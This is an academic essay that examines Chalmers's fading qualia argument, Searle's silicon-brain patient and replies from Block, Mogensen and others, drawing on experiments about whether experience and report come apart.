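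An identity theorist might say that chips cannot do everything neurons do, so the laws of nature rule out a silicon isomorph. Chalmers replies that this would not refute organizational invariance, because the principle only concerns what an isomorph would experience if there were one. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle could be true even if only neurons, glia and similar cells could make up an isomorph of a brain. But the identity theorist does not have to refute the principle to deny that there could be a headache without neurons, because the principle implies that there could be one only if an isomorph without neurons is possible. Chalmers would then ask about materials other than silicon, and she would need to show that none of those could do everything neurons do either.

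An identity theorist who grants that the chips work can accept that someone like Joe could exist and deny that rational, attentive people are always roughly right about their experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, defends this kind of reply to the dancing qualia argument. He does not find it at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience when the signals reaching the front of the brain are the same. Mogensen reports a related complaint from Block, that Chalmers calls Joe unimpaired only because he counts nothing but functional impairments. Someone who makes this complaint can leave open whether people like Joe could exist, and object only that Chalmers has given no independent reason to think they could not.

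An identity theorist can also accept that rich experience vanishes at a single small replacement, despite Chalmers's objection to jumps in the laws of nature. Mogensen defends a version of this reply, but he prefers to deny that there is a definite fact about experience at every stage. If experience is a kind of brain activity, and there is no definite fact about whether a mixture of cells and chips still counts as a brain, then there may also be no definite fact about whether there is any experience at that stage. Joe would not definitely see pink at any stage.

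Chalmers addresses this possibility in a later chapter of the book, while discussing whether thermostats have experiences. He says that there can be borderline cases of baldness, but that borderline cases of consciousness are much less plausible. He finds them especially implausible if, as he thinks, we cannot explain facts about experience in terms of more basic facts, the way we explain baldness by counting hairs. An identity theorist has less reason to agree, because she thinks that experience is a brain process, and brain processes can have borderline cases.

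Searle imagined a patient whose experience shrinks as the chips go in. The patient knows this is happening, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. He therefore judges his experience correctly, even though everything he says about it is wrong. If this case is possible, all five claims could be true together, so Searle's reply does not fit neatly into the list above. To rule the case out, Chalmers has to assume that functional isomorphs share their judgements as well as their words.

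## What did Searle think would happen to the patient?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle (1992) asks you to imagine that your brain is deteriorating and you are slowly going blind. Doctors implant silicon chips in your visual cortex, and your sight returns. The deterioration continues, so they keep adding chips until they have replaced your whole brain. Searle says the thought experiment is an old one and that he does not know who used it first. He describes three possible outcomes for the patient.

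Your mental life might continue exactly as before. In that case, the chips would have duplicated both the neurons' power to cause thoughts and experiences and their effects on your behaviour.

Or your experience might shrink while your behaviour stayed normal. The doctors hold up something red and ask what you see. You want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice, completely out of your control, say "I see a red object in front of me." Your experience eventually shrinks to nothing, and nobody around you notices anything wrong.

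Or your mind might remain intact while you gradually lose the ability to act on your thoughts. The chips keep your heart beating and your lungs working, but you cannot move. You hear the doctors decide that you are brain dead and might as well be unplugged, and you cannot object.

### Behaviour without consciousness

Searle used these cases to argue against a conceptual connection between consciousness and outward behaviour. He thought most of the philosophers he was criticizing believed in such a connection and also believed that brains cause conscious states. But he argued that a brain's capacity to cause consciousness is conceptually distinct from its capacity to move the body. The trapped patient, who hears his own voice say the wrong thing, behaves normally while his experience disappears, so normal behaviour is not enough for consciousness. The paralysed patient is conscious but does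 nothing, so behaviour is not necessary either. Searle pointed out that this kind of paralysis really occurs, since some patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, are completely paralysed and fully conscious.

Searle made the same point with a story about factory robots. Engineers build conscious robots to make finer discriminations on the production line, but the robots turn out miserable. The engineers then design unconscious robots that can make the same discriminations, and let the unhappy ones retire. He thought this was a coherent research project.

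Searle accepted that behaviour is part of our evidence for what other people feel, and that consciousness normally helps to cause behaviour. But he concluded that behaviour, functional role and causal relations are all irrelevant to whether conscious states exist. The silicon cases don't support so broad a conclusion. The patients in them behave as before, or think as before, but a patient can keep his behaviour without keeping his functional organization, and Searle did not stipulate that the parts inside the trapped patient's head still affect one another as his neurons did.

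Searle said that the trapped patient's chips had copied certain input-output functions but not the conscious mental life. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, replied that the story shows only that the patient's own consciousness is fading. Another consciousness may be taking over his body, one that calls itself by his name and recalls his memories, and the words he hears may be its words. Searle had already allowed that a conscious silicon brain was logically possible, so he could not dismiss this one as incoherent. Dennett thought that readers overlooked it because Searle had told them to imagine everything from the trapped patient's point of view. The doctors could never find out whether a patient was trapped, and even the patient could not find out whether another consciousness was present.

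Dennett also pointed to a later passage in the book, where Searle suggests that consciousness evolved because it makes animals more flexible, sensitive and creative. If so, a trapped patient whose body still shows all these qualities should suspect that something conscious is controlling it. Searle could answer that chips might achieve the same flexibility without consciousness, but he would need a reason to think that these chips do, and he gives none in his story. An identity theorist who holds that all experience is neural has such a reason, although Dennett would hardly accept it.

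### Searle's own prediction

Searle thought it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons, so he did not expect the patient's mental life to survive intact. He presented this as a factual claim that reflection alone could not establish. He did not say whether a real patient would end up trapped, paralysed or in some other condition.

Searle sounded less pessimistic about silicon elsewhere, as in his 1980 reply to Pylyshyn. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) wrote that, for all we know, a thinking machine might be made out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. These statements are compatible with his 1992 remark, since a person can think a result unlikely and still agree that only experiments will settle it.

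Searle's biological naturalism treats consciousness as a higher-level feature of the brain, much as solidity is a higher-level feature of a piston. In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, a review of Chalmers's book, Searle (1997) compared building an artificial brain to building a diesel engine that drives a car as fast as its petrol engine does. The diesel engine may work differently, but it needs at least as much power. Likewise, an artificial brain would need at least the minimum powers by which real brains produce consciousness.

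An identity theorist who holds that headaches are processes in living cells cannot accept the comparison with engines. She thinks a headache in silicon is impossible, however powerful the chips are, while Searle thinks it is only very unlikely.

Searle rejected identity partly because of how scientists reduce one thing to another. They could define heat as the motion of molecules by setting aside how heat feels. Doing the same with pain would set aside the very thing they wanted to understand. The materialist philosopher Paul Churchland, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books in 1994, called Searle's position unstable. He argued that in every scientific example of small-scale events causing a large-scale property, small-scale facts also make up that property. Taking energy away from water molecules causes water to freeze, but the solidity of the ice consists in the bonds between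 the molecules. He compared Searle's position to a microwave cookbook's explanation that vibrating molecules create friction, which in turn creates heat, when the vibration already is the heat.

Churchland did not discuss the silicon brain, and Searle could reply that pain is an exception to the pattern. But even if neurons only cause thoughts, the trapped patient's horrified thoughts must depend on something going on in his head.

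### Is there room for the patient's amazement?

Chalmers set the paralysed patient aside because someone who can no longer move is not a functional isomorph of his former self. The trapped patient seemed more relevant. Unlike Joe, this patient knows what is happening to him, but his knowledge has no effect on what he says.

Chalmers objected that there is "no room in the system" for this knowledge. Before the replacement, the patient believed that he saw something red. Now he supposedly believes that he sees nothing, wants to cry out, and is amazed at his own voice. Unless these states belong to something like a disembodied soul, some process in his head has to correspond to them. Chalmers argued that this process cannot be in the remaining neurons, because they are doing exactly what they would have done if the surgeons had replaced nothing, when they would have supported the usual beliefs.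 Searle would not want to say that the silicon supports the new beliefs either.

Chalmers found it almost plausible that a change of material could turn a few experiences from red to blue. But the trapped patient's thoughts change from "Nice basketball game" to "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" For this to happen, a law of nature would have to link the same organization to one set of thoughts in neurons and a completely different set in silicon. Chalmers considered such a law arbitrary.

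The objection assumes that beliefs depend on what happens in the brain. Searle accepts a weaker version of this than Chalmers needs, that two brains with exactly the same neurophysiology have the same mental states. The trapped patient has lost a great many neurons, so he could have new beliefs without violating Searle's principle. Chalmers also needs to claim that removing neurons while leaving the others as they were cannot by itself create a new belief.

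This further claim is plausible but not certain. If you cross out the last word of "I can see nothing wrong", the remaining words mean something different. Perhaps the neurons that remain after some are replaced could likewise amount to a different thought. But the patient needs a whole series of thoughts that fit his situation, such as realizing that he is blind when the chips reach his visual cortex and being amazed when he hears his voice say otherwise. Normally, people who go blind find out because the loss changes the signals that reach the rest of the brain. Chalmers's chips send the usual signals, so the loss has no effect on the other neurons. Even if those neurons came to support the thought "I am blind", the thought would be true only by coincidence.

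Searle's patient is easier to believe in than Chalmers's. Searle required only that the chips duplicate the input-output functions of the central nervous system as a whole, and he supposed that the regions responsible for consciousness, perhaps including the reticular formation in the brainstem, were deteriorating. So the patient's remaining neurons need not behave as they would in a healthy brain. The chips might control the speech muscles while some surviving neurons, cut off from those muscles, received no visual signals and responded as they would in anyone who had gone blind. Such a patient could know that he was blind and be horrified by what his voice was saying.

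If the surgeons change the patient's functional organization, his neurons would be in a different state, which could account for his amazement. But he would no longer be a functional isomorph of his former self, so he would not be a counterexample to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. If the surgeons preserve his functional organization neuron by neuron, he becomes relevant to the principle, but it is unclear where his amazement could come from.

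### The exchange of 1997

In his review of Chalmers's book, Searle said that the fading qualia argument begs the question. He asked readers to suppose that brain processes cause consciousness and that a robot has the right functional organization but nothing like those processes. The robot would then not be conscious despite its functional organization, and Searle thought nothing in Chalmers's argument ruled this out.

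The New York Review of Books printed Chalmers's response and a reply from Searle in May 1997. Chalmers complained that Searle had ignored his actual argument, which was that if organization did not determine experience, a person's experience could change massively without the person ever noticing. He also cited the page of his book where he said he had already rebutted Searle's own position.

Searle answered that "notice" has two meanings. A person may consciously notice a change, or a system may merely behave like someone who notices one. He accused Chalmers of assuming that conscious noticing must be matched by a change in the functional organization that produces noticing behaviour, which was what Chalmers had to prove.

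The distinction fits the trapped patient well, since he notices consciously but cannot show it. But Chalmers had argued that such a patient would require a bizarre law connecting physical states with the contents of beliefs. He repeated this in a further reply on his website and said that Searle had not addressed the point anywhere. Searle did not answer it in the 1997 exchange. He defended the possibility of noticing without noticing behaviour, but did not explain which processes in the patient's head would produce the new beliefs.

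Searle also claimed that patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome are conscious but have the same functional organization as unconscious people, because they behave in the same way. Chalmers replied that much goes on inside these patients' heads that does not go on in unconscious people. He was right, since two people lying equally still can differ completely in their functional organization.

### Can an identity theorist use the trapped patient?

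Searle's account of the trapped patient would let an identity theorist say that experience disappears as the chips go in, without saying that a rational person is hopelessly wrong about his own mind. But if she also applies her theory to beliefs, the account is even harder for her to defend than it was for Searle.

Suppose that beliefs, like experiences, are kinds of neural state, and that the belief that one is seeing red is a certain pattern of activity towards the front of the brain. Surgeons replace the patient's visual cortex with chips and leave the rest alone. The chips send the usual signals forward, so the usual pattern occurs. According to the theory, that pattern *is* the belief, so the patient believes he is seeing red. He does not have the neural state that ordinary blind people are in when they realize they are blind. The identity theorist could say that he also believes he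 is blind, but in a different kind of neural state. She would then be allowing beliefs to be multiply realized, which she set out to avoid.

She might suppose instead that the belief also involves the visual cortex. Replacing the visual cortex would then remove the belief without producing a horrified belief in its place. As the surgeons replaced other regions, more of the patient's beliefs would disappear, until he had no experiences and no beliefs about them. If the surgeons began at the front of the brain and left the visual cortex until last, he might keep seeing red for a while without any beliefs about it, while his voice reported it accurately.

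Place's version of the theory does not help either, because it treats beliefs largely as dispositions, which the chips preserve. The patient is still disposed to call the object red, to pick it out from green ones and to stop at a red light. So he presumably believes that he can see it, and there is no hidden belief that he can't.

The trapped patient is therefore the weakest version of the reply that experience fades. An identity theorist has a stronger reply if she says that the patient loses his experience without noticing, an outcome Searle doesn't list. She then doesn't have to explain how the patient could form new beliefs, because he keeps his old ones. But some of those beliefs are now false, and she has to explain how a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about what he is experiencing.

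## Could experience fade without the subject noticing?

An identity theorist can accept that experience fades. Joe, the patient halfway through the replacement, would then see tepid pink, believe that he sees bright red, and have no way of noticing his mistake. Chalmers thought it very unlikely that a rational person could be so wrong. Block defends the possibility in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). He argues that perception and thought differ in both format and content, so he sees no reason why one could not change while the other stayed the same.

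Block thinks that experience depends on something about our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character. He doubts that chips could do everything neurons do, but grants that they could for the sake of argument. He also agrees with Chalmers that replacing one neuron would not end a person's experience. So if Robot feels nothing, Block has to accept that someone like Joe is possible.

### How a judgement can outlast an experience

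Seeing bright red and judging that one sees it are different events, and on some theories they happen in different parts of the brain. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme, for example, holds that activity within limited regions at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience. Mogensen points out that such activity need not be available to introspection. A theory like Lamme's therefore suggests that even someone with a healthy brain could have a visual experience without being able to introspect on it.

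A simplified example shows how the chips could separate the vividness of an experience from the subject's judgment of it. Suppose that 1,000 neurons in a person's visual cortex respond when she looks at a red jersey, and that each sends one unit of signal forward when active. The more units reach the front of her brain, the more vivid she judges her experience to be. Suppose also that the activity of these neurons is the experience, which is more vivid when more of them are active. When she is alert, all 1,000 are active, so her experience is vivid and she judges it to be vivid. When she is drowsy, only 400 are active, so her experience is dull. Only 400 units arrive, so she correctly judges it to be dull.

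Joe also has 400 active neurons, because chips have replaced the other 600. But each chip sends its unit forward, as the neurons do, so all 1,000 units arrive and Joe judges that his experience is vivid.

No real brain is this simple, and nobody knows whether vividness depends on the number of active neurons. Still, the example explains why introspection works in ordinary people and why it would fail in Joe. Chalmers pointed out that when experience fades in drowsiness, functioning fades with it. In the example, they fade together because the same neurons make up the experience and send the signals. The chips take over sending the signals without adding to the experience. Schwitzgebel's reply to the dancing qualia argument relies on a similar arrangement.

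This reply is easiest to defend if the surgeons start at the back of the brain. Ordinary neurons then still produce Joe's judgement, so even someone who thinks beliefs are neural states can agree that he has a false belief. If the surgeons replace neurons at random, they may damage the belief along with the experience.

Joe could not correct himself by paying closer attention. Mogensen notes that people who try to examine their experience of a blue sky usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If Joe wonders how vivid his experience of red is, he will look harder at the jersey, and the usual signals will go forward again. Mogensen argues that if Joe's experience had changed in some other way but still represented the jersey as bright red, his failure to notice would not be very puzzling. But Chalmers's Joe experiences pink, so his experience seems to misrepresent the jersey, and his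 mistake is harder to excuse.

### A fuel gauge with the wrong wire

The identity theorist can compare Joe's introspection to a car's fuel gauge. For years, a float in the tank has sent a signal to the gauge, which has read full only when the tank was full. Then a mechanic disconnects the float and wires the gauge to a device that copies the old signal, so the gauge still reads full as the tank empties. The gauge's good record no longer gives the driver a reason to trust it, because that record depended on the float. Similarly, introspection has a good record in brains where neurons send the signals, but that record may be little evidence that introspection is reliable in a brain where chips send them.

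The comparison fails because a driver can check the tank with a dipstick or wait for the engine to stop. There is no similar test for experience, and Joe keeps telling shades of red apart and complaining about the noise of the crowd. If a car kept running for years, its owner would conclude that there was some kind of fuel in the tank, and a functionalist would likewise conclude that the chips support some kind of experience. Stipulating that the tank is empty assumes that the identity theorist is right. She also has to explain what Joe's experience was doing before it faded, if he can manage so well with less of it.

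The mechanic's device is also cruder than Joe's chips because it always sends the same signal, while the chips respond to what is in front of him. If the players changed into blue uniforms, he would say so. His reports are still accurate about the uniforms and about which colours he can tell apart, and are wrong only about what it is like to see those colours.

### Is there anything wrong with Joe?

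Chalmers's principle covers only rational beings with no "functional pathology". He argues that Joe has none because Joe seems sensible in conversation, draws reasonable inferences from his beliefs, and shows no sign of a psychiatric disorder.

Block replies that whether Joe counts as healthy depends on what "functional pathology" means. An experience of pink normally enables a person to judge that she is seeing something pink. Joe's experience of pink doesn't do this, and he may even insist that he is not seeing pink. In this sense his introspection fails, which looks like a pathology. Joe is normal only in the sense that his parts affect one another as the parts of a healthy brain do, which leaves out what his experiences are like.

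Block sees no neutral reason to prefer the sense in which Joe is healthy. Chalmers might prefer it because he thinks functional organization determines experience, but then his argument for functionalism would assume functionalism.

Block also considers whether Chalmers could avoid the term and simply list the conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception. Joe is neither distracted nor deceiving himself. But Joe's own condition would also make introspection unreliable, and Block thinks that leaving it off the list again assumes what Chalmers has to prove. He also argues that a list based on everyday life is a poor guide, because some neurological patients make mistakes about themselves that healthy people never make. To learn what counts as a fault, scientists would have to study how experience produces judgements.

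Joe's rationality also does not show that his introspection works. Block describes the mechanisms of rationality as mainly those of reasoning, evaluating, thinking and deciding. All of these could work perfectly in Joe even if they had lost contact with his experience.

Block's reply risks making Chalmers's principle trivial. If every massive mistake about one's own experience counts as a pathology, then nobody without a pathology can make such a mistake, and no possible case could refute the principle. Block can avoid this by defining the pathology by how the judgements are caused. On that definition, Joe has a pathology because his experience no longer produces his judgements in the normal way, and he would have it even if the judgements happened to be true.

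A functionalist will answer that Joe doesn't have this fault. If the chips support experience as well as neurons do, his experience is still vivid and produces his judgements. But Chalmers asks us to suppose, for the sake of argument, that Joe's experience has faded. If it has, the connection between his experience and his judgements is faulty, and Chalmers needs a further reason to call him healthy.

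Block's argument is stronger than Chalmers's on this point, although Joe's case may still seem incredible for other reasons. Mogensen finds Block's complaint understandable and thinks Chalmers's assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis. But he also finds something bizarre in Joe's case, and he would not be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument.

### What ordinary cases can show

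The evidence from ordinary people fits two principles equally well. Chalmers's principle is that people are roughly right about their experience if their brains are organized normally and they are paying attention. The other is that people are roughly right if their experience produces their judgements in the normal way. Every healthy person so far has met both conditions. If Joe's experience has faded, he meets only the condition about organization, so we could not learn which principle applies to him by observing more ordinary people.

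Block illustrates this with a theory he does not take very seriously. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose have proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. Joe has fewer microtubules than an ordinary person, so on this theory his experience could be poorer even though he talks the same way. Hameroff and Penrose could say that in every familiar case, microtubule activity causes people's reports about their experience. They would expect those reports to be accurate, but would not expect the same of reports that chips cause. Block says he could defend his own, vaguer view the same way.

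But this defence is available to almost any theory that ties experience to something all known people share. Someone could claim that experience requires a liver, and dismiss the reports of anyone with an artificial one. The defence shows that Chalmers has not refuted the biological view, but it gives no reason to believe it. An identity theorist needs independent evidence that experience is a neural process.

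Block also compares Joe with Bertrand Russell's suggestion that the world might have come into existence a moment ago, complete with misleading evidence of a past. The suggestion is absurd, but that does not make it impossible. The comparison does little to weaken Chalmers's argument, because he claims only that Joe is implausible, and he himself mentions a world created five minutes ago as something not to take seriously. The identity theorist has a better reply, which is that surgeons have tampered with Joe, while we have no reason to think that anyone has tampered with the evidence of the past.

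The philosopher Michael Tye defends a version of the fading qualia argument that relies less on observation. He finds it hard to believe that a fully rational being could be radically mistaken about its own experience. Block objects that this is only an armchair judgement. Tye also argues that if Robot felt nothing, his word "pain" would have come to express a new concept, and that the way he acquired it would be puzzlingly different from how any other concept is acquired. Block replies that a concept of a feeling includes something like a sample of that feeling. He would therefore expect Joe's concept of pain to differ from ours, and Robot's to contain a sample of nothing.

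### Integrated information theory

Some scientists reject functionalism without claiming that experience has to be biological. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the theory's measure, Φ, as how far the whole system influences its parts while they keep their distinct functions. The theory implies that a conventional digital computer would lack consciousness, however intelligently it behaved.

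*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes how two systems can respond to inputs in the same way, or even pass through the same sequence of overall states, and still differ in integrated information. It also reports a model by Graham Findlay and colleagues in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a fundamentally different causal structure.

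Two pairs of switches show how this can happen. In the first pair, at each step, switch A takes B's previous position and B takes the opposite of A's previous position. In the second pair, B flips at every step, and A flips only if B was on. Both pairs cycle through four overall states, so each state of one pair can be matched with a state of the other. But in the first pair each switch affects the other, while in the second A never affects B.

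The two pairs are not functional isomorphs in Chalmers's sense, because their parts depend on one another in different ways, so examples like this do not contradict organizational invariance. They also do not show that Joe's experience would fade. If each chip affects its neighbours just as the old neuron did, an integrated information theorist might expect the silicon brain to be conscious.

The conflict with Chalmers is clearer in another of his cases, in which homunculi replace the neurons and then gradually take over one another's tasks until one does all the work and keeps written records of every neuron's state. Chalmers thinks the system would still have experiences if its causal organization survived. An integrated information theorist who thinks this arrangement resembles a conventional computer would expect consciousness to disappear along the way, although the system's reports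 would not change. Like the identity theorist, she would then have to say either that experience vanishes suddenly or that it fades while the subject is wrong about it.

*On the utility of toy models* argues that the dispute with functionalists depends on how well each theory explains human consciousness, and that building more sophisticated machines will not settle it. An identity theorist can agree, since a successful neural theory of human experience would give her a reason to distrust Joe's reports.

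### Could Joe ever find out?

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a Chip Test, in which doctors replace parts of a person's brain with chips and ask her to introspect. If her experience seems as vivid as before, she can conclude that the chips support consciousness. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021) argue that Schneider's tests have an "audience problem". People who worry that a system has the wrong architecture for consciousness should, for similar reasons, doubt that passing the test shows that it is conscious. This objection doesn't depend on experience fading, but anyone who thinks experience might fade unnoticed has little reason to trust a patient who says that it hasn't. Mogensen cites their article, along with Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), for comparison with Block's willingness to reject Chalmers's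 assumptions about introspection.

Identity theorists who accept that Joe's case is possible face a problem that is easiest to see with pain. Joe has a mild twinge, but he sincerely complains of a throbbing headache and asks for a strong painkiller. The identity theorist has to say that Joe is wrong about how much his head hurts, even though he is conscious, sane and paying attention, and most people would think that nobody is in a better position to know.

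The identity theorist can still hold that introspection is reliable in ordinary brains, where no chips make up for missing neural activity, so she need not conclude that our own headaches are milder than we think. But she must give up the idea that sanity and careful attention are enough to protect a person from massive mistakes about experience.

A patient who believed the identity theory could read the surgeon's notes and infer that his headache must be mild. But a man with an intact brain who was given the same notes would draw the same conclusion while his head throbbed. Neither man could tell how strong his pain was by attending to it.

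## Do experience and report come apart in real people?

Chalmers claimed that rational, attentive people are roughly right about their experience, and he based this claim on the cases we know. If psychologists found people who were badly wrong about their experience, it would be easier to believe that Joe is mistaken about his headache.

Real people would support the identity theorist's case only if they resembled Joe, who has normal cognitive access but much poorer experience than he reports. Most research has looked for the reverse, experience that a person cannot report.

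### Sperling's letters

In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling published experiments in which people saw a grid of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four letters, though they often said they had seen more. In other trials, Sperling sounded a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared to tell people which row to name. They then named about three of the four letters in that row. Because they could not know in advance which row they would have to name, they must have kept information about roughly nine of the twelve letters until the tone sounded. When the tone came a second later, it gave them little advantage.

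Block accepts these people's accounts of what they saw. On his reading, they experienced nearly all the letters in detail but could hold only about four in the kind of memory that supports report and reasoning, so they experienced more than they could access cognitively.

Other researchers accept Sperling's results but explain them without unreported experience. The brain might have stored most of the letters unconsciously until the tone brought one row into consciousness. Or people might have experienced only fragments of most letters and thought they had seen whole ones. This would be partial awareness, which *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* defines as a state in which some features of a stimulus are accessible and others are not. Another possible explanation is that all the letters were accessible, since people could have named any row the tone picked out. The philosopher Ian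 Phillips argued in 2011 that the tone may come early enough to affect which letters people experience in detail.

In 2014 Zohar Bronfman and colleagues repeated the task with coloured letters. People could judge how varied the colours were in rows they were not trying to remember, and they still remembered just as many letters from the row that mattered. This seemed to support Block, since it suggested that people can see colours outside the focus of attention without doing worse at the main task. But *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* reports three experiments from 2022 that provided evidence against this further from the centre of gaze.

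If Block is right about Sperling's participants, they experienced more than they could report, whereas Joe experiences less than he reports. Block's opponents may help the identity theorist more. If they are right that people experience only fragments of letters but believe they have seen the whole grid, then people overestimate their experience, as Joe does. However, these people are mistaken about a brief glimpse, and they cannot name most of the letters they claim to have seen, while Joe can name everything he claims to see.

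### A noise that people notice when it stops

Sperling's participants knew that they had seen letters, but Block's view would have stronger support if people had experiences that they denied having at the time. *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness* (Block 1996) gives the example of noticing that the refrigerator has just stopped humming and feeling that you had been hearing it all along. You may have experienced the hum without paying it enough attention to report it. Block grants that there are other explanations. For instance, your experience of the hum and your access to it may have weakened together until the change caught your attention.

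Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) based an experiment on the refrigerator example in *Experiencing without knowing?*. Participants listened to a mixture of sounds, such as cats, a siren and a tone, and answered questions about what they could hear while the sounds went off one by one. In two thirds of the 48 trials, a quiet pink noise, a kind of steady hiss, played throughout and was the last sound left. At that point participants said whether they heard anything. The noise then stopped abruptly, and they said whether they had noticed a change. Finally, they heard two hisses and chose the one that had been playing.

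The 103 participants denied hearing the noise but noticed its end in 12.3 per cent of the trials that included it. The researchers analysed 40 people who had at least four such trials. In those trials, they chose the right hiss about 71 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. They were right about 82 per cent of the time when they had heard the noise while it was playing. When they noticed neither the noise nor its end, those with enough trials to analyse did no better than chance.

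To check whether people had worked out what the noise was like just from hearing it end, the researchers played another 40 people a burst of it lasting 30 to 50 milliseconds at the end of a tone. Those who said they heard something did no better than chance after the shorter bursts and chose correctly about 58 per cent of the time after the longest.

Amir and colleagues conclude that people experienced the noise without having access to it. They admit that they cannot fully rule out unconscious processing, because there is no agreed way to tell it apart from experience without access. Their main argument against it is that the noise was the same in the trials where people missed its end, so any unconscious processing should have been the same too. But attention varies even when the sound stays the same. When someone's brain happened to register the noise more strongly, that person might have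 been more likely to notice it stop and better at recognizing it, without having experienced it while it played. The difference between trials where people noticed the end and trials where they missed it was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

Even on the researchers' own reading, the participants denied an experience they had, whereas Joe reports one he lacks. The result would still count against Chalmers's general claim about introspection, because these people were healthy, were listening for sounds and knew what the experimenters would ask. But they were wrong only about a faint hiss, and they realized their mistake as soon as it stopped.

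### Viewers who miss the loss of colour

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tracked people's gaze as they explored lifelike scenes in virtual reality. The headset kept the colour around the point of their gaze and removed it everywhere else. According to Science News Explores' *You don’t see as much color as you think*, 160 college students took part. The vast majority noticed nothing when 70 per cent of the scene lost its colour, and almost a third noticed nothing when only 5 per cent was still in colour. In a further study, people also missed the loss of colour from a large part of their view while deliberately attending to its edges.

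If the viewers' experience was mostly grey and they took it to be colourful right to the edges, they were wrong about most of their visual experience, and they overestimated it, as Joe does. Of the experiments on healthy people described here, this one comes closest to his case.

But the viewers may have been right about their experience and wrong only about the scene. Caroline Robertson, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the brain is probably filling in much of what we perceive. If it filled in the missing colour, the viewers did have a colourful experience, as someone does in a dream. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, asked in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* whether people's memory of a scene explains why it seems colourful throughout.

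Block could instead argue that the viewers' experience did turn grey but they had no access to the change. Our poorer colour vision away from the centre of gaze does not settle the matter either. *What is visible across the visual field?* (2021) found that this decline does not mean that peripheral vision is incapable of representing colour as central vision does. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) warn more generally against dismissing what people say about their experience. If someone misses a change but insists that her experience was rich, both are reports that a theory has to explain, and researchers should not use the first to dismiss the second.

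Even if the viewers' experience was grey, they differed from Joe because they could not tell that a tree at the edge of the scene had lost its colour. Joe would notice at once and say so. The viewers had poor information about colour and overestimated how much of it they saw, whereas Joe's information is excellent.

### Does experience need the front of the brain?

Whether unreported perception is conscious depends partly on which brain activity experience requires. According to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Lamme thinks that report needs a wider exchange involving the frontal and parietal regions, but that experience does not. By contrast, according to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, a perception becomes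 conscious only when a widespread network makes it available to many of the brain's systems at once.

Researchers have tested such theories by recording brain activity in people who see things but do not have to report them. According to a summary by Mudrik and colleagues, removing the need to report greatly reduces activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, while activity in the sensory areas stays largely the same. This is roughly what Lamme would expect. But most of the studies still found that activity in some prefrontal areas changed with what people saw.

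Other recent experiments compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory, which also places visual experience mainly at the back of the brain. The experimenters showed people images for different lengths of time. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, as integrated information theory predicts. There were also brief bursts of activity in frontal and parietal areas, as global workspace theory predicts, but mostly when an image appeared and seldom when it vanished.

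Mudrik and colleagues conclude that the evidence counts against the strongest versions of both kinds of theory, one holding that sensory activity is enough for experience and the other that brain-wide sharing is necessary for it. They propose that experience requires both a suitable kind of content and some form of access to it. Without access, they say, the content is unconscious, though it can become conscious later. They apply this view to the hiss that people noticed only when it stopped. Liad Mudrik had helped run that experiment, and in 2023 she and her co-authors had presented it as evidence of experience without access.

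Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, replied that researchers cannot disprove Block's view by defining consciousness so that it requires access. He is right, but defining it so that it does not require access would not settle the question either, and we cannot tell from the recordings whether activity that a person cannot report feels like anything.

This dispute is about experience without access, so it matters less for Joe than one might expect. Mudrik and colleagues allow that a system might have access to its own states without any experience, and say that their proposal does not commit them to functionalism. An identity theorist could therefore agree with them and add that Joe's chips give him access without the right kind of content. If Lamme is right, the identity theorist can say that chips at the back of the brain have replaced the activity that was the experience.

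In *Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind*, Shea (2012) proposes relying less on reports by studying phenomenal consciousness as a natural kind, like water. People first identified water as a familiar liquid, but once they knew its underlying nature, they could recognize samples that were not liquid. Similarly, scientists could start with experiences that people report, discover what these have in common, and then look for it where there is no report.

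An identity theorist might hope to show in this way that Joe's experience is faint, whatever he says about it. But every reported experience that scientists could start from involves both a pattern of activity and the neurons that carry it, so they would still have to decide whether the neurons are part of what experience is, as hydrogen is part of what water is, or whether the pattern is enough.

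### Patients who are wrong about seeing

Examples of access without experience are harder to find. The neurosurgeon Bogen, in *An example of access-consciousness without phenomenal consciousness?*, noted that Block and those who accepted his distinction readily gave examples of experience without access but not of the reverse. Bogen's proposed example was the right half of the brain in a split-brain patient, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves. The right half processes a lot of information and might do so without experience, though Bogen recognized that it might have its own. It also usually cannot speak, so it makes no false claims like Joe's.

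A better-known candidate is blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when pressed to guess where a light is or which way a line slopes, some guess far better than chance. Block does not count this as access without experience, because the patients cannot use the information freely, without being prompted. He imagined a "superblindsight" patient who prompts himself and finds that he knows what is there. Even this patient, who would have visual knowledge without visual experience, would correctly say that he does not see it.

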